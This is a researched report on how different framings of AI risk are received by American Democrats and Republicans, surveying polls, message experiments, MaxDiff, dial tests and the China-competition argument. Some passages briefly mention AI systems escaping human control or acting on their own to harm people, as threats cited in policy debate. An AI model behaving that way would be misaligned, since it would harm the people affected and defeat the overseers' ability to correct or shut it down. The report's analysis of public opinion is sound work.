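# How different framings of AI risk are received on the American left and right

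## The competing framings and what Americans already think

People who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which risk to talk about. A campaigner with a minute of a senator's time can usefully discuss layoffs, what chatbots tell teenagers, or the chance that AI kills everyone, but not all three. Political scientists call this choice framing, which means stressing one aspect of an issue so that the audience judges the issue by it. The choice is harder in the United States because Republicans and Democrats may not respond to the same argument, and most federal legislation needs votes from both.

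Six framings make up most of the public argument. In their plainest form they sound like this:

- National security and China: "If China gets the most powerful AI first, its military will use it against us."
- Jobs: "These companies are building a machine to do your job for less."
- Children: "No company should get to test its chatbot on your child."
- Human dignity: "A machine must never take the place of a parent, a pastor or a friend."
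- Loss of control: "Companies are building systems that they may not be able to shut down."
- Extinction: "Advanced AI could kill every person on Earth."

Speakers often treat loss of control and extinction as one risk. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Extinction, the death of all humans, is the worst thing that might follow, but someone can warn about loss of control without mentioning extinction.

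A framing effect is the change in opinion caused by stressing one aspect of an issue instead of another, or instead of giving no message. If 60% of people who read a message about jobs support a new AI law, compared with 52% of similar people who read nothing, the framing effect is 8 percentage points. The partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on one question, and it can change independently of the average. Suppose the two parties have equal numbers and start with the same level of support. A message that raises support by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 6 among Republicans would raise the average by 2 points but also open a partisan gap of 16 points.

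Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, not what they say about it when a pollster asks. Someone can be sincerely worried about AI and still never consider it when voting.

### Moral reframing

The main reason to expect the left and right to need different messages comes from moral psychology. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues argue in their moral foundations theory that American liberals base their moral judgments mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If so, a sound argument from fairness can still leave out much of what a conservative listener cares about.

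Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer turned this into a method of persuasion, now called moral reframing, in which a speaker argues for a position from the audience's values rather than the speaker's own. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that newspaper opinion pieces and public-service videos about the environment relied heavily on harm and care. They then ran an experiment in which some participants read about the damage people do to nature and the duty to protect it, with pictures such as a clear-cut forest. Others read about pollution as contamination, with pictures such as a person drinking filthy water, and a third group read something unrelated. The contamination text largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

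In their second paper, *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and conservatives to write an argument for English as the official language that would persuade liberals. Only 9% of the liberals and 8% of the conservatives appealed to the other side's values. Most of the others argued from their own side's values, and many appealed to neither side's. In further experiments, participants read arguments supplied by the researchers. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to equal rights. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument presented the armed forces as a place where poor people and minorities can get a fair chance.

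Most later studies point the same way. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) found that conservatives viewed Donald Trump less favorably after reading a criticism of him based on loyalty, and that a fairness-based criticism of Hillary Clinton had a similar effect on liberals. Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) found that a candidate with a progressive economic program gained support among conservatives and moderates by presenting it in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. But Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) tried to raise support for climate policy by stressing its benefits for health, the economy and the community instead of the climate, and found essentially no effect. They changed the topic more than the moral value, so their result does not refute Feinberg and Willer, but it does suggest that people who have already heard a great deal about an issue are hard to persuade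 by describing it differently.

If the theory carries over to AI, the China framing should work better on the right because it appeals to loyalty, and so should the human dignity framing because it appeals to purity. The children and jobs framings should work better on the left because they appeal to care and fairness. These are guesses from the theory. Feinberg and Willer, however, studied issues that had already split the parties, and they aimed to persuade people who started out opposed. On AI, many of the people they would be trying to persuade are already worried.

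### Where opinion starts

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

The center also asked what the government's priorities should be. About 8 in 10 respondents said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story on the same survey. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did of competing with China. Labow notes that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans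 gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation. Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about competition with other countries.

These results partly fit the guess from moral reframing. China does lean right as a priority. Protecting workers should lean left if its appeal rests on fairness, but it does not lean much either way. Human control belongs to no obvious moral foundation and appeals to both parties about equally. Rating a priority is not the same as responding to a message, so these answers cannot settle how well a framing works, but they do show where an audience is already receptive.

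Other pollsters found the same worry with much smaller partisan gaps. In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 29–June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). That gap is 5 points, compared with the 22 points AP-NORC found on nearly the same question four months later. Part of the difference may come from wording or sampling, since AP-NORC recruits its panel at random while YouGov's members sign themselves up. The partisan gap may also have widened between the polls. By September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing that one would help China, which gave Republicans who follow him a new reason to say the pace is fine. Two polls by different organizations are not enough to separate these explanations.

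A poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Poll results on competition with China depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the AP-NORC survey, nearly half of Americans called competing with China on AI highly important, but they didn't have to give anything up for it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 1,001 registered voters had to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, and only a fifth chose rapid development. Republicans, conservatives and older voters were more likely than others to choose speed, but most people in every group still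 preferred caution. Politicians can therefore cite a poll to support either competing with China or going slow.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives the longest view of the parties. It draws mainly on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The Democratic figure was up from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023. Republican concern had fallen 9 points since 2023, which puts it at about 59% that year, some 13 points above Democratic concern. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar balance in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, where 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI very or extremely risky for society.

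In Pew's headline, "views on regulation differ" refers to trust in regulators, not support for regulation. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. The parties are much closer on whether there should be more regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

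Trust in the government to regulate AI probably depends more on who is in the White House than on AI itself. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have become the more skeptical party about the government's ability to regulate the technology. Overall, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in that ability, up from 62% in 2024. In May 2026, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found a similar split, in which Democrats and independents mostly doubted that policy would ensure appropriate use and Republicans were divided. People on the left and right therefore have different objections to a message that ends with "so the government must step in", and those objections may well swap sides after the next change of president.

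| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 48.7% | 47.0% | 2 |
| AI advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI developing too quickly (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
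| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, March 2025) | 36% | 54% | 18, Republicans higher |

### Concern without salience

None of these questions measures salience. Each brings up AI before asking for an opinion, and people can answer that human control is extremely important without giving anything up. To measure salience, pollsters ask an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, or have people rank AI against prices, health care and immigration. An issue can score 80% when pollsters ask about it directly and still barely appear in the answers to an open question.

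Surveys suggest that Americans worry more about AI's risks to society than about its risks to themselves. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% rated AI very or extremely risky for society, while 24.1% rated it that risky for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 40% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting a negative effect on themselves. Chatbot use has risen along with concern. About half of adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though the earlier survey worded the question differently. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

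Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, illustrates the difference better than the percentages do. He put job losses first, including his own, and could picture driverless trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, a road he drives. When he talked about machines turning against people, he brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where it all goes. He seems to take both risks seriously, but he connected only the first to his daily life.

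On most divisive issues, campaigners need to win over opponents, which is the purpose of moral reframing. On AI, the more pressing task is to make the issue more salient to people who already agree, and the second is to do so without driving the parties apart. These tasks can conflict because a fight between the parties is one of the surest ways to get an issue into the news. A campaign could probably make AI more salient by making it a Democratic cause against Trump, whose handling of AI 67% of adults disapprove of in the AP-NORC survey.

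One argument for doing that is that a party that took up the issue would have a reason to keep it on the agenda, which a vague consensus does not provide. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet: by Labow's figures, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. The argument against it is what happened with climate change. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, and about ten years later more than 30 points separated them. Concern among Democrats grew a good deal in that time, but Congress still did not pass a comprehensive climate law, because by then too few Republicans would vote for one.

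## How framings are tested and what each test can show

Researchers can test whether a message about AI would raise concern in both parties or in only one. Campaigners and pollsters mostly use five methods, which measure different things, so a message can do best in one kind of test and have no effect in another. Yet they tend to report the results in the same words, such as "our strongest message" or "tests best with Republicans".

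### Message experiments

A message experiment tests whether reading a message changes what people think. Researchers recruit a sample and randomly assign each person to a group, or arm. Each arm reads a different message, except for a control group that reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers subtract the control group's average answer from each of the others. Because assignment is random, the arms should be similar in party, age and earlier opinions. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

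The experiments behind the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) follow this design. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves, all before 2025. The messages were about bias in AI, where a system trained on data from an unequal society repeats that inequality, so the experiments don't directly test any of the six framings. The waves compared 6, 12 and 14 messages, which left about 225 people in each group. The control group went straight to the questions, and everyone else had to keep a message on the screen for at least 30 seconds.

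The main finding was that explaining where the data come from helped people see that biased AI can harm poor people and communities of color. FrameWorks Institute's graphs show changes of about 3% to 7% relative to the control group for these explanations, and some of them are too small to rule out chance. Participants had to look at the explanations for at least 30 seconds, which probably helped, and voters don't have to look at a campaign ad for that long.

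Comparing a message with no message can also make its framing seem more effective than it is, because any message reminds people of the subject. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, an experiment from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, four different messages all made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health notice.

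An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used much longer messages. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The control group read only a one-sentence definition. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by about a third as much, 0.21 points. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

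Each article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education together, so the experiment cannot show which of these topics caused the effect. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed no one from the control group, which had no article to read, so the people left in the other two groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group to begin with.

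The length of a message may also matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages, 55% of people who read that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read no message. The effect on regulation seems to depend on the topic. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation.

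A single message is also a poor stand-in for a whole framing. If a well-written message about jobs beats a clumsy one about China, the result reflects the quality of the writing. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* says that in the company's own tests of political ads, the average score for an issue mostly reflects how good the ads on that issue happened to be. Swayable adds that the top 10% of ads persuade people whatever their topic, but it picked those ads because they had scored well, so some of them were probably lucky. A fair comparison of two framings needs several messages for each, preferably by different writers.

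The differences in persuasiveness between framings may be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed many experiments that compared one type of message with another. The typical difference was a correlation of about 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and the type that was more persuasive on average could easily be less persuasive in the next study.

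A message experiment cannot show whether the message would work outside the survey, where people have to notice it first. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Opinions about AI are probably easier to change than a vote in a general election, where most people follow their party. Still, a gain of several points in a survey is closer to a campaign's best case than to its likely result. The results can also go out of date. Brookings says American opinion on AI has turned sharply negative over the past year, after the FrameWorks and *Science Communication* surveys.

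### Why differences between the parties are hard to detect

Random assignment never produces perfectly matched arms. By luck, one arm will have a few more worried people than the other, and the smaller the arms, the more this matters. Take an experiment with 1,000 people in two equal arms and a question on which about half of them support a new AI law. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

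√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points. If the message seems to raise support by 8 points, the true effect is probably somewhere between 2 and 14.

If the sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, each party has only 250 people per arm, and the margin of error for the effect within each party grows to about 9 points. The difference between the two parties' effects combines the errors of both, so its margin is about 12 points.

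Many report writers mistakenly conclude that a message works on one party but not the other because its effect is larger than the margin of error in only one. For example, a message might raise support by 10 points among Democrats, with a margin of error of 9, and by 5 points among Republicans, which is within the margin of error for that group. But the difference between the two effects is 5 points, with a margin of error of 12, so the message could actually work better on Republicans.

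Halving a margin takes four times as many people, which gets expensive quickly:

| People in the experiment | Margin on the overall effect | Margin within each party | Margin on the difference between the parties' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 17,000 | 1.5 points | 2 points | 3 points |

If the true difference between the parties were exactly 3 points, an experiment with 17,000 people would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 35,000 people. Asking the same question before and after the message reduces the number needed. If the first answer predicts the second well (a correlation of 0.8), about 6,000 people give the precision that would otherwise take 17,000. Few experiments on AI messages come near even 6,000, and many divide their samples among a dozen messages,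 so most claims that a message works better on one party than the other rest on samples too small to show it. In the FrameWorks surveys, 40% of respondents were Republicans or leaned that way, which is about 90 people per message and would give a margin of about 15 points on a yes-or-no question. FrameWorks is right not to rank its messages by party.

### MaxDiff

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a cheaper way to compare many messages. JMP's *MaxDiff Design* (2025), a guide from a statistics software company, describes the respondent's task: from a small set of options, pick only the one you like most and the one you like least. Seismic, a nonprofit that works on public opinion about AI, ranked AI messages this way. A respondent might see four messages on one screen, choose the most and least compelling, and then do the same with a different four. The simplest score for a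 message is

(times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown.

If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, it scores (40 − 15) ÷ 100 = +0.25. The table below gives invented results for five messages, shown to respondents four at a time. The last column gives results, also invented, from a large message experiment that the same researcher later ran on all five.

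| Message | Picked best | Picked worst | MaxDiff score | Rise in support for an AI law after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | +0.25 | 4 points |
| B | 32 | 18 | +0.14 | 7 points |
| C | 25 | 22 | +0.03 | 6 points |
| D | 16 | 30 | −0.14 | 3 points |
| E | 12 | 40 | −0.28 | 5 points |

Message E scores lowest by a wide margin but still persuades people, slightly more than message A does. These results are compatible because the scores only compare the messages with one another. On every screen, people pick one "best" and one "worst" message, so the scores add up to zero whether all five messages are excellent or all five are useless. A message can therefore get a negative score without putting people off, if they liked the other messages more.

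Sawtooth Software's *Anchored MaxDiff* uses ice cream to illustrate the problem. Someone who doesn't eat sugar can still pick a best and a worst flavor, and the answers may look just like those of someone who eats ice cream every day. Adding questions that are not relative, such as whether each item matters to the respondent at all, gives the scores a fixed point, or anchor.

Comparing the parties has the same problem. A message about China that ranks first among Republicans and last among Democrats doesn't necessarily divide the parties, because Democrats may like all the messages a good deal while Republicans like none of them much. In *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, Schramm and Lichters (2024) make the general point that relative scores are hard to compare between respondents. MaxDiff works well for cutting thirty messages down to five, but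 it cannot show whether any of the five would change anyone's mind.

### Forced-choice polls

In a forced-choice poll, the pollster writes two opposing statements and asks which comes closer to the respondent's view, usually swapping the order for half the sample. The Fox News question about careful or rapid AI development used this format. The method shows which statement people choose when they can't choose both.

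When a poll asks people to choose between two statements, the result depends heavily on how well the pollster has put the losing side's case. "Careful development that manages the risks" does well against "rapid development", but it would do less well against "keeping American soldiers safe from Chinese AI weapons". The poll also can't show whether either statement persuaded anyone, because it doesn't measure how the same people would have answered without reading them. A pollster can partly fix this by giving each half of the sample a different version of a statement, but the poll then becomes a small message experiment and has the same sample-size problem.

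### Dial tests

In a dial test, a few dozen people watch a speech or an ad while turning a dial, often from 0 to 100, to rate how much they like what they hear. Software averages the ratings second by second and plots them as a line across the video, often with one line for each party. Afterwards, a moderator replays the places where the line jumped or dropped and asks people why. Engagious, a research firm, has tested AI messages this way. The method is good at finding the phrase that makes an audience's approval drop. For example, it might show that Republicans liked a speech until they heard the words "international treaty", which an average rating for the whole speech would not reveal.

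A few dozen people cannot represent either party, though, and a high dial score measures approval, not persuasion. People turn the dial up for things they already believe, so a speech made entirely of such things would score very well but might not change anyone's mind.

Researchers disagree about how well people's own ratings of a message's persuasiveness show whether it persuades. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* defends using such ratings, citing a randomized study in which anti-vaping ads with higher ratings did more to reduce people's later susceptibility to vaping. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* is more cautious. It says that liking a message and changing one's mind often go together, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily persuade them. Ratings seem good enough to rule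 out bad messages but too weak to show that a highly rated one works.

Campaign professionals can't reliably tell from reading messages which ones will persuade people. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which professionals and ordinary people tried to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would work on Republicans and on Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

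### Candidate experiments

The last method measures vote choices instead of opinions. Respondents see two invented candidates side by side and choose one, then repeat this with several more pairs. A computer randomly assigns each candidate a party, a position on AI and usually other details such as age, occupation and views on taxes. Researchers then compare how often candidates with different AI positions win, averaging over all their other traits. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) uses this method in a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and family life.

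The strength of the design is that it shows how much a candidate's position on AI matters compared with party. Suppose that candidates who want strict AI rules win 54% of the time and their opponents 46%, while respondents choose the candidate from their own party 80% of the time. Then the AI position affects respondents' choices, but far less than party does. Researchers can also estimate how the AI position might affect a primary by looking only at pairs of candidates from the same party.

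However, the experiment shows every participant the AI position right next to the candidate's name. In a real race most voters may never hear it, so the results are weak evidence of how salient the issue is. The averages can also mislead about what most voters want. If 30% of voters always choose the candidate who favors stricter AI rules, and the other 70% slightly prefer looser rules but nearly always vote by party, candidates who favor stricter rules will win more often even though most voters prefer looser ones.

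### Who pays for the tests

Universities pay for some of this research, but candidates, advocacy groups, companies and think tanks pay for much of it. Swayable says that in 2025 it ran tests for most of the congressional campaigns in battleground districts and for many advocacy groups. A campaign choosing its next ad wants an accurate answer and has good reason to keep it private. A group that wants to show Congress that voters are on its side needs a number it can publish, and it usually words the question to get one. Published results come disproportionately from tests meant to show public support.

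A sponsor can bias a result without being dishonest, because it chooses which messages to test, how strong to make the opposing case, and what counts as success. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute found that describing AI as a computer process without awareness reassured people who had thought it might one day take over. They counted this as an improvement because people began to see AI as a technology that humans can control. A group that warns about loss of control would count the same result as a failure. The institute's toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), now includes the advice to describe AI this way, though some of its readers will want the public to have the worry that these messages reduce.

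Readers also need to know what the sponsor left out. FrameWorks asked people whether they supported specific policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and how much AI would matter to their vote. Its published graphs cover only beliefs about how AI works and whom it hurts, and only for the messages it recommends. There may be an innocent reason, but the missing results are the ones someone would most want when choosing a message to win support for a law.

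Sponsors often have good reasons not to publish a disappointing test. A group whose message backfires on Republicans doesn't want its opponents to know, and a finding of no effect gives it little to publicize. Leaving out these results can make a useless message look effective. If ten groups each test a useless message on their own 1,000 people, the best of the ten will on average seem to raise support by about 5 points through luck alone. If only that group publishes, the public record will contain a single test, of a message that appears to work.

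The best protection against selective reporting is to see every test, including the failures. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues did this for campaign ads in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (2024), using Swayable's complete archive from 2018 and 2020, which covers 146 experiments on 617 ads with more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences between ads, and common theories of what makes an ad persuasive were little help in predicting which would do best. They conclude that testing helps campaigns find better ads, but mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to run those ads widely.

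## National security and competition with China

Republicans care more than Democrats about whether the United States leads the world in AI, as the theory behind moral reframing would predict. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of those aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say China was ahead in AI (30% compared with 43%), so a belief that the country is losing doesn't seem to explain their greater concern.

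This makes China an obvious topic for anyone seeking Republican votes for AI safety. But two arguments about China share much of their wording and lead to nearly opposite policies.

### The security case for AI safety

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for framing AI safety as a national security issue. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. The paper lists three threats: rival states that use AI to dominate others, terrorists who use it to make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control.

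The national security framing appeals to people who worry about loss of control because it places their concern alongside China and terrorism. A defense official can agree that an AI system nobody can control is a security problem without a theory of what goals machines might have.

Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that "a race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states." A country that hurries could lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and have a weapon its rivals can't match. Its rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already exists.

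Their other proposals are less dramatic. They want governments to track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from moving them. They want companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model. They also want developers to build in safeguards that detect and block people seeking help with weapons. Governments and companies already take similar measures, such as tracking nuclear material and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Campaigners can therefore take these requests to officials who already do similar work, instead of asking Congress to create a regulator for superintelligence.

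Congress also listens to this kind of argument. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, criticizes the habit of invoking China to win support. She calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The debate over chips suggests she has a point. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a bill that would require location verification mechanisms on certain chips, a measure Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend. ArcaMax quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, on "winning the AI arms race" and the Democrat Gregory Meeks accusing the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race".

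### Two messages about China

One message, the security message, is that China and other adversaries must not get dangerous AI. The other, the speed message, is that America must build AI faster than China does.

| Decision | Security message | Speed message |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for weapons misuse before release | Require it | Avoid it if it delays the release |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Require it, even if it slows researchers down | Leave it to the companies |
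| Publishing the weights of the strongest models | Restrict it, because adversaries can download them | Often allow it, so that other countries build on American models |
| State AI laws | Keep them unless federal rules replace them | Block them |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Restrict it | Usually restrict it |

Both messages give reasons for chip controls (the last row), which causes much of the confusion. A politician's vote for the controls doesn't show which message he believes, so a safety campaigner who wins Mast's support on chips can't assume that he will also support testing American models before release.

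*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives many examples of the message that America must develop AI faster than China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI rules could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on the most advanced models. Democrats have used the message too, usually alongside a call for safeguards. In his farewell address, Joe Biden warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats, but insisted that America, not China, must lead its development.

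A serious safety argument for moving fast is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for a democracy to get there first, and a long lead would let it slow down when the work becomes most dangerous. In testimony to Congress in 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, but also argued that an American pause would hand AI's power to adversaries. A senator could have taken his testimony as a case for strict testing or for avoiding any delay.

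### What voters choose

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. In both parties, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option specifically included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Respondents were therefore choosing between a security message and a speed message, although people often cite the result as a vote for safety over competition with China.

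In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. This is slight evidence that the security message appeals more to the right.

In the Fox News poll of December 2025, about 8 in 10 voters chose careful development of AI over speed. This poll is harder to dismiss as advocacy because a Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran it together. Voters disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The president's low share is a problem for advocates of the security message, who tend to favor oversight by agencies that answer to the president.

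The polling firm Change Research has asked about the trade-off more bluntly. In its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more favored the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities for strict rules in both parties. Republican support may have slipped since then, but the difference could also come from mentioning China, since the earlier question was about companies becoming less competitive globally.

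People who choose caution in these polls still care about the race with China. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 65% of voters in March 2025 supported trying to preserve America's lead over China, and 62% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win, but its respondents didn't have to weigh winning against other goals.

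The RAND survey also found that people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership in it as more important but weren't any more worried about China leading. RAND infers that worry about Chinese AI comes mostly from worry about China. If that is right, campaigners who use this framing are relying on an attitude that has little to do with AI and could weaken if relations between the two countries improve.

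### When China comes up as an argument

A poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project found that support for caution on AI can fall quickly when people consider competition with China. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for rapid development rose to 33%. The poll is undated but evidently old, since its summary presents a 2022 White House document as a possible basis for future laws.

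| Poll | The choice | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or build as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules even if innovation slows, or fewer rules even if risk grows | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
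| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limit rapid development, or allow it | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after the China prompt | The same | 50% | 33% |

The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17 after one prompt, a large change that probably overstates the effect of the argument itself. The pollsters had no control group, and repeating a question right after giving people a reason to change their answer encourages some of them to change it. Respondents also heard no counterargument, such as that a hurried American lab might lose control of its own system. Still, 8 in 10 respondents favored caution when Fox News mentioned China in one of the answer options, whereas support for caution fell considerably when pollsters presented China as a threat, as opponents of an AI law will.

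Proper experiments on this are scarce. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes one. They surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and told all of them that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article:

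- An official of the National Security Council said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Participants then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI, even if that worsened the race, and with cooperating with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages. Neither Hawking's warning nor the article about staying ahead of China had much effect on either answer. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27%.

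Warnings about war may not be more persuasive than appeals to national pride, since Hawking's article contained much the same warning and didn't work. Musk may have been the more persuasive messenger in 2018, or the result may be partly due to chance. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how raising the subject itself affects people's views. The chapter doesn't report a comparison between the parties. With about 500 people in each group, such a comparison would have had a margin of error of about 12 points on a yes-or-no question. The experiment also measured views on military spending and cooperation, which may not change in the same way as views on regulating AI companies.

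Respondents didn't see the two policies as alternatives. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and on average they weakly agreed with both. People can therefore favor both being careful with AI and outbuilding China, until someone explains that one may rule out the other. A campaigner who says only that Chinese AI is dangerous leaves listeners free to support both. To change that, she probably has to name the restraint she wants and explain why it makes Americans safer even if it slows American AI development.

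### Does security language make regulation look like surrender?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, thinks the race argument has already done great damage. He argues that once AI becomes a contest for national survival, a rule that delays American companies by a month seems to put survival at risk, and the legislator who proposed it has to answer the charge that she is helping Beijing. Abiri calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could.

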